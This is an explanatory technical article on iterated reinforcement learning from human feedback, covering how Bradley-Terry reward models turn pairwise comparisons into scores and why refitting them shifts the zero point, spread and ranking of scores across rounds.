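# Shifting Reward Scales in Iterated Preference Learning

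## How preference-trained reward models are fitted and refitted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgements about its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for one, and developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A judge, who may be a paid annotator, a user or another AI model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any single answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to write answers that score higher.

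In iterated preference learning, developers repeat the whole procedure. The improved language model writes new answers, judges compare them, and the developers retrain the reward model on the enlarged set of comparisons, then train the language model against the new scores. Each cycle is called a round. Retraining the reward model is called a refit, whether it starts from scratch or from the last version. The language model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

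Refitting a reward model can change the score it gives to the same answer. If the policy's answers averaged 2 in one round and 3 in the next, the answers may have improved or the scale may have shifted, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

### From comparisons to scores

People seem to find it hard to score outputs consistently on an absolute scale, such as marks out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements of clips one to two seconds long, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported that people judging text in early trials struggled to draw fine distinctions consistently when they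 had to give a number. Both observations come from working experience rather than controlled trials of raters.

A second argument for comparisons does not depend on human inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer supplied the true total reward of each clip, which ruled out rater error. On the robotics tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons still worked much better than fitting it to the totals, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

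Comparisons record which of two answers a judge prefers, but not by how much. According to the concluding chapter of the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, ratings capture this cardinal information but bring calibration problems, since one rater's 7 may be another's 5. A common compromise, described by Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to ask how strongly the judge prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points. Even then, several projects have kept only which answer was preferred when fitting the reward model.

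So no judge ever states that an answer deserves a 3. The number comes from a statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, under which every output has a score r and the log odds of one output being preferred to another equal the difference of their scores. Written as a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. The formula uses only the gap, so scores of 3 and 2 yield the same prediction as 103 and 102.

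To build the reward model, as Lambert explains, engineers usually take a language model and attach a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B. The loss is 0.31 (using natural logarithms) if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Training then changes the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave the other outcome, which is 0.27 towards a wider gap if the judge picks A and 0.73 towards a narrower one if the judge picks B. If 73 judges in 100 pick A, these changes cancel at a gap of almost exactly 1 (73 × 0.27 against 27 × 0.73), and the gap settles there. In practice, judges compare most pairs only once, so the gap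 must be estimated from what the model learned on similar pairs.

Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to chess Elo ratings, which use the same arithmetic. The difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Elo's units are smaller, with 400 points representing odds of ten to one, so a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The ratings are also updated in a similar way. After a game, both players' ratings change by an amount that grows with how surprising the result was, and *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* therefore treats Elo as a form of stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. The parallel also suggests a caution about comparing reward scores. An Elo rating of 1,800 has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, and it cannot be compared with an 1,800 from another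 pool unless some players have competed in both.

### Training the policy: score minus KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the rest is fairly ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts probability towards answers that scored well. Without some restraint this goes wrong quickly, because the easiest way to a high score may be text that no reader would want. Developers therefore deduct a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

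R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy, ρ(y|x) its probability under the reference policy, and β a coefficient that sets the weight of the penalty. Take an answer that training has made ten times as likely as it used to be. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1, the value they chose for summaries of news articles, the deduction is 0.23 points. With β at 0.03, their value for Reddit posts, it is 0.07. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the deduction takes its name, the KL penalty, from this.

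Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. For some tasks, the penalty also has to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it alone for this when they trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful style, because the judges assessed only style. In all these uses, the score and the penalty are terms in one sum, so how strict a given β is depends on the units of the score.

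### Why a refit becomes necessary

The penalty slows the policy's departure from its starting point but cannot prevent it, and should not, because training is meant to change the policy. Eventually the policy produces outputs unlike any in the comparisons, and the reward model must extrapolate to score them. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the reward model for the video game Pong captured only part of the goal. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to volleys that repeated the same sequence endlessly.

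How much a refit helps depends on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues found that judges preferred the policy whose reward model was refitted to one whose reward model was fitted only once, by 71% according to their introduction and 64% according to their results table. For story continuations, which needed few labels, judges saw almost no difference.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model from September 2024 agreed with the judges on 72.5% of comparisons from the latest batch in its training data, but on only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. A refit that included the last of these batches raised agreement on it to 74%. The policy may not account for the whole drop, because the product and its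 traffic were also changing over those months. Still, a developer who had kept the September model would have been training against a reward model that did little better than chance on the newer data.

### Continuous updating and batches

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes asynchronously. One trained the policy on the current scores, another sent pairs of clips to people, and the third kept fitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this in their summarisation runs. They fitted the reward model before policy training began and refitted it 19 times during training. Each refit started from the original language model with a randomly initialised output layer and made a single pass through every label collected to date. So, apart from a rescaling step, the scores before and after a refit shared only the starting model and the older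 labels.

They did not recommend the arrangement. A bug in any one part broke the whole run, faults were hard to trace while everything was changing at once, and a careless annotator's labels might already have gone into the reward model before the team identified that person. They advised working in batches by collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, freezing it, training the policy to completion, and only then collecting comparisons of the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this a year later, retraining on the accumulated comparisons each time, though they acknowledge that they did not repeat the steps exactly and changed their labelling and training procedures during the project.

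Whether the reward model is updated continuously or in batches also determines when its scores shift. Continuous updates change the scores while the policy is still learning from them, whereas batch updates keep them fixed for a whole round and then change them abruptly.

Large projects in 2025 and 2026 mostly work in batches, periodically retraining the reward model on outputs of the current policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the leading pipelines this way. Firms that sell human comparisons typically deliver them weekly, according to Lambert, which also encourages batching. Lambert adds that the mix of human and AI judgements behind the newest models is not public. Some developers don't retrain a reward model at all; the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its scores from an open reward model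 that others had already trained.

Continuous updating is also still in use. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared a periodic scheme, which trained a new reward model and a new policy from their initial state after every 25,600 comparisons, with an online one that adjusted both after every 64. The full online algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance of a single fit to 200,000. However, a larger model replaced the human judges, so the experiment had no annotators who could tire or change their minds.

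### What can move between rounds

Christiano and colleagues briefly raised two problems in the section on training the policy in their 2017 paper. They wrote that the learned reward function "may be non-stationary", so they chose training algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. They also wrote that "the position of the rewards is underdetermined by our learning problem", so they rescaled the scores before use. The second problem exists even in a single fit, but iteration connects it to the first because each refit can set the underdetermined part of the scale differently. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which repeatedly refining the reward brings it closer to what the policy now produces but makes the objective less stable.

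Score drift is any change in the score of an unchanged output from one refit to the next, and it can take quite different forms. The invented numbers below are for three outputs that stay the same while the reward model changes.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Refit that moves the zero point | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Refit that stretches the spread | 4 | 2 | 0 |
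| Refit that re-ranks | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second and third rows are changes of units. In the second, every score has risen by 3 and the predicted preferences are unchanged. In the third, the order is the same but the reward model has become more confident, and its predicted chance that a judge prefers A to B has risen from 73% to 88%. Someone who knew the shift or the stretch could convert the new scores back into the old ones. This doesn't work for the last row, because the estimated order of A and B has changed. The developers may have wanted that change, if the first fit had the order wrong and new comparisons corrected it.

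The judges' standards may also change between rounds, even if the reward model tracks them perfectly, because the instructions differ, new people have joined, or the same people have seen better answers and come to expect more. Nie and colleagues kept their annotation guidelines steady so that labels from different periods would agree. But when their twelfth version began to scatter emoji through its replies and users' engagement suffered, they adjusted the guidelines for later versions. A reply full of emoji could then lose a comparison that it would have won a few months earlier. Since the team trains each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, the score of such a reply becomes a compromise between the old and new standards.

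## Why comparisons leave the zero point and spread of scores open

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, adding a constant c to every score leaves all of a reward model's predicted preferences unchanged. The loss is the same for every value of c, so collecting more comparisons can't determine c. Bradley and Terry originally worked with positive strengths s = e^r, where A beats B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Multiplying every strength by the same positive constant leaves these probabilities unchanged. For example, doubling every strength adds about 0.69 to every score.

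In a neural reward model the freedom is visible in the last layer. As Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write it, the layer computes

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the list of numbers with which the language model represents the prompt and answer, w is a list of weights, and b is a single number added to every score. Because b cancels in every comparison, the comparisons never push it up or down. Leaving b out doesn't settle the zero point either, since training can still raise or lower all the scores together through h. With a randomly initialised output layer, as in Ziegler and colleagues' refits, even two refits on identical comparisons could put zero in different places.

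### One free constant for every prompt

Judges usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward r(x, y) leaves every preference probability unchanged. A dataset with 50,000 prompts therefore has at least 50,000 zero points that its comparisons can't determine. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes each prompt as having its own Bradley-Terry model, which the reward model merges with the others into one set of parameters.

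Suppose a reward model scores two haiku 4 and 3, and two answers to a tax question 1 and 0. Adding 10 to both tax scores would fit the judges' choices equally well, so those choices don't support ranking the worse haiku above the better tax answer. Averages over many prompts have the same problem. The haiku average 3.5 and the tax answers 0.5, so a half-and-half mix averages 2. If tax questions rise to 80% of the mix, the average falls to 1.1 even though no answer has changed.

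Comparisons across prompts would fix these constants relative to one another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt and argued on theoretical grounds for cross-prompt ones. But these give the judge an odder task, such as deciding whether a haiku is better as a haiku than a tax answer is as tax advice.

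In games and robotics, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each step, so comparisons leave the zero point open when the clips are equally long. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, showed judges pairs of 25-step clips. Adding c to the reward for every step adds 25c to both scores, which cancels when they are compared. It would not cancel if the clips differed in length, because the longer clip would receive c more times. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that in an idealised setting, unlimited comparisons of clips of any length leave no constant free. These comparisons can even include an empty clip, whose total reward is zero by definition. The zero point is therefore open because of the kinds of comparison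 people make, and different comparisons could in principle determine it.

### Chains of comparisons between old and new outputs

If judges compare A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C follows by addition, although nobody has compared those two. Statisticians picture the outputs as dots and the comparisons as lines between them. Any two outputs that a path of lines connects have a determined gap, and each separate cluster of dots has its own free constant. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, accordingly state that fixing one constant identifies all the scores provided that the graph is connected. (This assumes that one set of scores can fit the comparisons at all, which fails if, for instance, judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.)

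This matters for iteration because each round produces new outputs. If judges in the first round compare only the first policy's answers with one another, and judges in the second round compare only the second policy's, the data don't show how much better the second policy is. The reward model could score all of the second policy's answers five points higher or lower without changing the loss, even if it ranked the answers within each round perfectly.

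A single comparison between the two groups connects them but doesn't yield a usable gap between their scores. Ford proved in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however one divides the outputs into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If the new answers win every comparison with the old ones, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. This is a problem for a policy that has improved a great deal. In *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) suggest analysing the two groups separately in such cases, which means giving up a common scale.

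Reward-model datasets contain far fewer comparisons than the statistical theory requires. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 matches per chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each answer is compared with only one other, so N answers have N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 answers, that is roughly a million, but the dataset has only 50,000. Its comparison graph consists of unconnected pairs, and the scores in each pair can be shifted by a separate constant without changing the fit.

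Yet the reward model gives every answer a score on what looks like one scale. It can do so because it scores all answers with the same parameters instead of estimating a separate score for each, and these shared parameters connect answers that the comparisons leave unconnected. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which a competitor's score is a weighted sum of known features. They compare it to predicting a new sports team's ability from its line-up and funding.

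In a simple linear reward model, one feature might be whether an answer cites a source. Two answers to the same prompt can differ on this feature, so comparisons on thousands of prompts help to estimate its weight, which the model then applies to answers that nobody has compared. But two answers to a tax question are both about tax, so that feature cancels in the difference between their scores, and the comparisons provide no training signal for its weight. Any bonus or deduction that tax answers receive as a group must come from the starting parameters or from the overlap between this feature and others. Real networks don't have such tidy features, but their scores for tax answers as a group depend on the same kind of extrapolation.

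Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough, a neural network can learn to predict preferences well and recover the reward up to a single additive constant. Their guarantee is an average over pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, so it doesn't carry over to a policy that has just been through another round of training, because its answers come from a different distribution.

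### The unit that the logistic formula sets

With enough repeated comparisons, the data determine the size of the gaps between scores, but not the zero point. For example, when judges pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, doubling the fitted gap from 1 to 2 raises the average loss from 0.58 to 0.67. Ibarz and colleagues wrote that because their reward model learned only from comparisons, "its scale is arbitrary". This claim, which others often repeat, is right about the zero point but too strong about the spread.

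Comparisons can reveal how far apart rewards are only because judges are inconsistent. Skalse and colleagues compare a judge whose errors follow the logistic formula with one who makes no errors. Unlimited comparisons from the perfect judge reveal only the order of the outputs, and multiplying all the rewards by any positive number leaves the choices the same. The imperfect judge errs more often when two outputs are close in value, so the error rate indicates how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

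Scores are therefore measured in units of the judges' inconsistency. In Sun and colleagues' version, each annotator sees the true values plus a personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.8. If annotators are noisier than this, the fitted scores shrink. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes simulations with a temperature that controls the noise in the labels, and doubling it has the same effect as halving every gap. If judges labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2, doubling the temperature would lower their accuracy to 75%, a gap of 1.1. If a developer replaced careful annotators with hurried ones between rounds, the gaps could shrink in the same way even if the outputs stayed the same.

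Disagreement between people has a similar effect. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model can represent split votes only by narrowing the gap between two answers' rewards, so two answers that divide people can end up as close together as two that everyone finds about equal. The alternative they study gives each answer both an average reward and a variance. Comparisons then no longer fix the unit of reward, because multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by assuming that the noise is the same in every comparison, so its unit is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

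The assumption could fail for individual pairs as well as for whole rounds. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who attend more closely to some pairs than to others. A 73% preference could come from a gap of 1 under full attention or a gap of 2 under half attention, and the percentages alone can't distinguish these cases. The paper proves that a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not help. Multiplying all the scores by a single factor can't correct for attention that varies from pair to pair.

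### What determines the spread in practice

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that most pairs have only one label, so the gap between the two responses' scores can't be estimated from an error rate, and standard RLHF has to rely on how the model generalises between comparisons. The training target for a single pair is a probability of 1, and *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) observes that only an infinite gap can reach it.

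*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The estimated gap between the first and second is close to 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. The best-fitting gap between the first and third is plus infinity if the first wins, which has a 73% chance, and minus infinity if it loses. Either way, the fit places the second and third options infinitely far apart, although they are equally good.

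Real training runs are finite, and their length helps determine the spread of scores. If one free gap g starts at zero and grows by gradient descent, it satisfies g + e^g = t + 1, with time t measured in suitable units. The gap reaches 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 points. In a real reward model, other pairs affect the same parameters and slow this growth, but the gap still tends to grow. Hong and colleagues tracked two 3-billion-parameter reward models through a pass over the data and found that the internal representations of chosen and rejected answers moved steadily further apart. The length of the output layer's weight vector stayed near its starting value of 1, so they attribute the growth in scores to the representations.

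Developers have other reasons to stop early. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons rose after the first pass through the data. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass, so the developers made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then trained on about 350,000 better ones. They also set the target probability for a pair from their most trusted data to 0.999 instead of 1, which corresponds to a finite score gap of 6.9, and the target for a tie to 0.5, which corresponds to a gap of zero. Another team could reasonably choose 0.95 instead of 0.999, and its gaps would level off at 2.9.

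Regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values, also limits the gap. For one pair with one label, adding (λ/2) × g² to the loss makes the gap g settle at 1.6 when λ is 0.1 and at 3.4 when λ is 0.01, although the judge's choice is the same in both cases. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) limits the gaps with a different penalty, a KL term in the reward model's own training objective, which keeps the predicted preferences from going all the way to 1.

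The reward scale may also stretch unevenly within a single run. Xie and colleagues show that the size of a training update depends on both how wrong the prediction is and how far apart the two answers lie in the model's internal representation. On the benchmark they used, reasoning pairs, which may differ by a single logical error, lay closest together and received the weakest updates. After one training pass, the score gap between a sound proof and a subtly flawed one may therefore be smaller than the gap between a refusal and a harmful answer, even if judges are equally sure which answer is better in each pair.

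The spread of many real reward models' scores can fairly be called arbitrary, though for a different reason than the zero point. Unlimited, well-behaved data would determine the spread but not the zero point. In practice, refitting a model on more comparisons, with a new learning rate or a different group of annotators, can change the spread even when people's preferences stay the same.

### Summing to zero or fixing one item

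Statisticians who fit Bradley-Terry models remove the free constant by adding a constraint. Two common constraints are making all the scores sum to zero and fixing the score of one reference item at zero. If the comparisons are connected, both give the same gaps between scores and the same predictions, and subtracting a single number from every score converts one set into the other.

Fixing one item's score at zero gives different standard errors from making the scores sum to zero. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a university department's March 2020 survey of favourite online activities, in which 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 activities. The statistical software used the first activity listed, "Virtual Meeting", as its reference, although it had been compared only 8 times. With its score fixed at zero, "Virtual Meeting" appeared to have no uncertainty, while the other 20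 activities all had very wide confidence intervals. When the scores summed to zero instead, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others had fairly narrow ones.

With item k as the reference, every score becomes r(i) − r(k), which includes the uncertainty in r(k). Over n items, the variances add up to their total under the sum constraint plus n times the variance of r(k). Wu and colleagues prove that the sum constraint gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint, and they recommend it for that reason. But the standard error of the gap between two given activities is the same under either constraint, so the wide intervals produced by a reference item make the comparisons look less informative than they are.

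Their recommendation concerns a fixed set of items. The drawback of the sum constraint is that adding an item can shift every existing score, because zero is the set's average. Suppose outputs A, B and C score −1, 0 and 1. A new output D beats C in 88 of 100 comparisons, which places it 2 points above C, at 3. The four scores now sum to 3, so restoring a sum of zero means subtracting 0.75 from each.

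| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before D, scores sum to zero | −1 | 0 | 1 | |
| After D, scores sum to zero | −1.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| After D, A held at −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Before D, sum zero, divided by standard deviation | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | |
| After D, sum zero, divided by standard deviation | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 1.52 |

The predicted preferences among the old outputs are unchanged. A judge still has a 73% chance of preferring B to A and an 88% chance of preferring C to A. But C's score has dropped from 1 to 0.25, so someone tracking only that score would think C had got worse. Progress also looks smaller than it was, because D is 3 points above the average of A, B and C, but its new score is only 2.25 above their old average of zero. Fixing A's score at −1 avoids both errors, provided that judges have compared A often enough for its position to be reliable.

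Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further distortion. Adding D raises the standard deviation of the scores from 0.82 to 1.48, so the rescaled gap between C and A shrinks from 2.45 to 1.35. Read as Bradley-Terry scores, these gaps would imply that judges prefer C to A 92% of the time before D is added and 79% afterwards, although the true figure is 88% throughout. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their rewards in much the same way. At regular intervals, they set the mean to zero and the standard deviation to 0.05 over all the clips that judges had labelled so far, a collection that grew as the policy learned.

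A penalty on the squared scores has a similar effect to the sum constraint, because among all sets of scores with the same gaps, the one that averages zero has the smallest sum of squares. If a model has a separate score for each output and no comparison connects the old outputs with the new, the penalty centres each round's scores on zero. The two rounds then appear equally good on average regardless of their actual quality, which makes the missing comparisons easy to overlook.

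Hong and colleagues adapt the sum constraint to neural reward models by penalising the square of the average score in each training batch. They propose this penalty to restrain extreme scores, and in their experiments the lengths of the internal representations varied less. But a pair scored 5 and −5 adds nothing to the batch average, so the penalty does not directly limit the gap within a pair. It directly affects prompts whose answers all score high or all score low, pulling the per-prompt constants towards zero.

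## What retraining on new comparisons does to the scores of old outputs

Retraining can change the score of an old output even if no judge has looked at that output again. The reward model scores every output with the same parameters, so updating them on this month's comparisons also changes the scores of last month's outputs. Part of the change is due to chance in training, and the rest depends on which outputs the new comparisons cover and who judged them.

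### A new output layer

The simplest cause of shifted scores is a newly initialised output layer, as in Ziegler and colleagues' refits. A comparison changes the layer's weights only along the difference between the two answers' internal representations. Features the answers share, such as being English prose, add the same amount to both scores, so the comparison doesn't correct it. That amount stays close to its random starting value and helps set the model's zero point.

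As an invented but realistic example, suppose the representation has 4,096 entries, the part common to all answers has entries of about size 1, and the output layer's starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 1/64. The common part then adds the same random amount to every score, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two refits with separately drawn layers would typically differ by about 1.4 points, which is the gap between two answers when judges prefer one 80% of the time. Keeping the previous round's output layer removes this source of drift.

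Scores also move when a team holds almost everything constant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained nine reward models from the same starting model, with the same random seed and the same 5,997 pairs in the same order. Only the target probabilities differed, and only on pairs that isolated particular features, such as headers or list markers. The score for features they had not edited still moved by about 0.065 standard deviations. An ordinary refit, with new comparisons and a new seed, would presumably change old scores more.

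### Closer pairs and the spread

As a policy improves, judges more often have to choose between two good answers. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 on 14 weekly batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Annotators recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Over time the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of clear wins fell, which Meta attributed to the improving policy. Because the batches grew, the last three contained 45% of all the comparisons.

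If the Bradley-Terry model holds, adding near-ties to the training data need not shrink the spread of scores. Suppose each unit of clarity adds 1 point to the reward. Judges then prefer an answer that is 2 units clearer 88% of the time, and one that is 0.2 units clearer 55% of the time. Both percentages imply the same weight for clarity, so adding the second kind of pair leaves the old scores unchanged, though near-ties give a less precise estimate of the weight.

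The spread of old scores shrinks if a feature that separated early answers matters less among later ones. For example, judges in the first round might prefer answers with citations 88% of the time, because the answers without them tend to be careless. In the second round all the answers are careful, and a citation wins only 55% of the time. A simple reward model with one weight for citations must fit both rounds. If the rounds are equally large, the pooled preference is 71.5%, and the score gap between an old answer with citations and one without falls from 2 points to 0.92. If the second round supplies 80% of the data, the gap falls to 0.47. Judges would still choose between the two old answers exactly as before. A larger network could learn that citations matter more among careless answers and keep the old gap, provided that enough of the old comparisons remain in the data.

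How a team handles near-ties also affects the spread of scores. Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2's reward models, which pushed scores further apart when annotators reported a stronger preference. In one version, the margin was 3 points for "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for the progressively weaker ratings. If the shares of these four ratings changed from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the average margin would fall from 2 points to 1, and the loss would push scores apart less. A larger dataset tends to widen the gaps, because a single pass through it involves more updates. The net effect is hard to predict, so the team has to measure it.

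### Corrections among high-scoring answers

Retraining is meant to change some scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. The reward models had become less reliable at higher scores, and the researchers believed this was because they had too few comparisons between very good answers. Policy training makes this problem worse because it steers the policy towards high-scoring outputs, where the reward model has the least data.

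To solve this, they had the best current policies write the answers that judges compared. Those answers should score near the top of the range, where data were scarce. The team then added the new comparisons to the older data and trained new reward models and new policies. Because this kind of training makes a policy's answers less varied, they gave judges several versions of the policy at once.

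The final reward model agreed with judges on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original models, 70% of those from an intermediate stage (in which an earlier reward model had picked the best of several answers), and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Better answers are harder to tell apart, even for a reward model that has trained on them. To check that the new comparisons helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the original models and another using the same number split evenly among all three kinds. Judges clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The training settings were also the same, so the improvement must have come from the kind of comparisons. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better-calibrated scores at the top of the range.

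Retraining on new comparisons can change old scores unevenly. Suppose the first reward model scored four answers 0, 1, 3 and 6. Its training data included few answers as good as the last two, and the gap of 3 between them predicts that judges will prefer the better one 95% of the time. In new comparisons of similar answers, judges prefer the better one only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4. After retraining, the scores might be 0, 1, 3 and 3.4. The order is the same, but no single shift and stretch converts the old scores into the new ones, because only the gap between the top two has shrunk.

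Even with weekly refits, crowdworkers' choices showed smaller gains during policy training than the final reward model's scores had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because Bai and colleagues had computed the predictions on stored conversations that differed from the live ones. They also suspected that score gaps don't add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 points above C, and both gaps are well calibrated, they would still expect judges to prefer A to C less often than a gap of 4 implies.

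### When no set of scores fits every comparison

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* provides a test of whether score gaps add up. The test sums the log odds that judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the total is zero, because each output's score is added once and subtracted once. The same holds for any longer loop. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, the sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise could explain, so no single set of scores can reproduce those votes exactly.

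Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these data still produces scores, but they are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. The paper constructs a case with three answers whose true order is A, B, C. Judges usually choose the better answer in each pair, but they notice B's advantage over C much more readily than A's advantage over either. Suppose they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives B a score of 1.1, A a score of 1.0 and C a score of 0. B scores highest because judges prefer it to C so often, even though they usually prefer A to B.

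Now suppose the policy improves and produces C only a tenth of the time, with A and B equally common. About 69% of the comparisons are then between A and B, and the best fit becomes 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B. The refit now ranks A above B, reversing the earlier order, although no judge has changed their mind. Collecting more comparisons in either the old or the new proportions would not change the ranking those proportions produce.

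The best fit can also depend on the policy if consistent scores do exist but the network can't represent them exactly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume this is normally the case, because human judgement is more complicated than any reward model. Training then finds the parameters that work best on the answers in the comparisons. Once the policy has changed, other parameters would generally work better on its new answers, and training on unlimited comparisons of the old policy's answers would not find them.

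One proposed method refits the reward model on the same comparisons with new weights. For each answer in a pair, it divides the answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it, then multiplies the two ratios to get the pair's weight. The weight is 4 if both answers have become twice as likely, and 1 if one has become twice as likely and the other half as likely. The scores of old outputs therefore change without any new judgements. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this method produced better policies than standard RLHF.

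Once the policy has changed a lot, the weights can let a handful of comparisons dominate the fit. If both answers in a pair are ten times as likely as before, the pair gets a weight of 100. Raising every weight to a power below 1 reduces this problem (a power of one half turns 100 into 10) but brings back some of the error the weights were meant to remove. Old comparisons also provide limited information about kinds of answer that rarely appear in them, which is why Bai and colleagues kept collecting new ones.

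### Meta's reward models on old and new batches

Few developers publish how successive reward models perform on the same data. Nie and colleagues do so for four reward models for Meta's social chatbots, trained between September and December 2024. They trained each model on all the comparisons available at the time and tested it on four dated batches. The results below are for the version of the task in which annotators read an existing conversation and compared possible replies to it. Bold figures are for batches the reward model had not been trained on.

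| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | **57.2%** | **55.8%** | **57.5%** |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | **55.7%** | **55.5%** |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | **61.9%** |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

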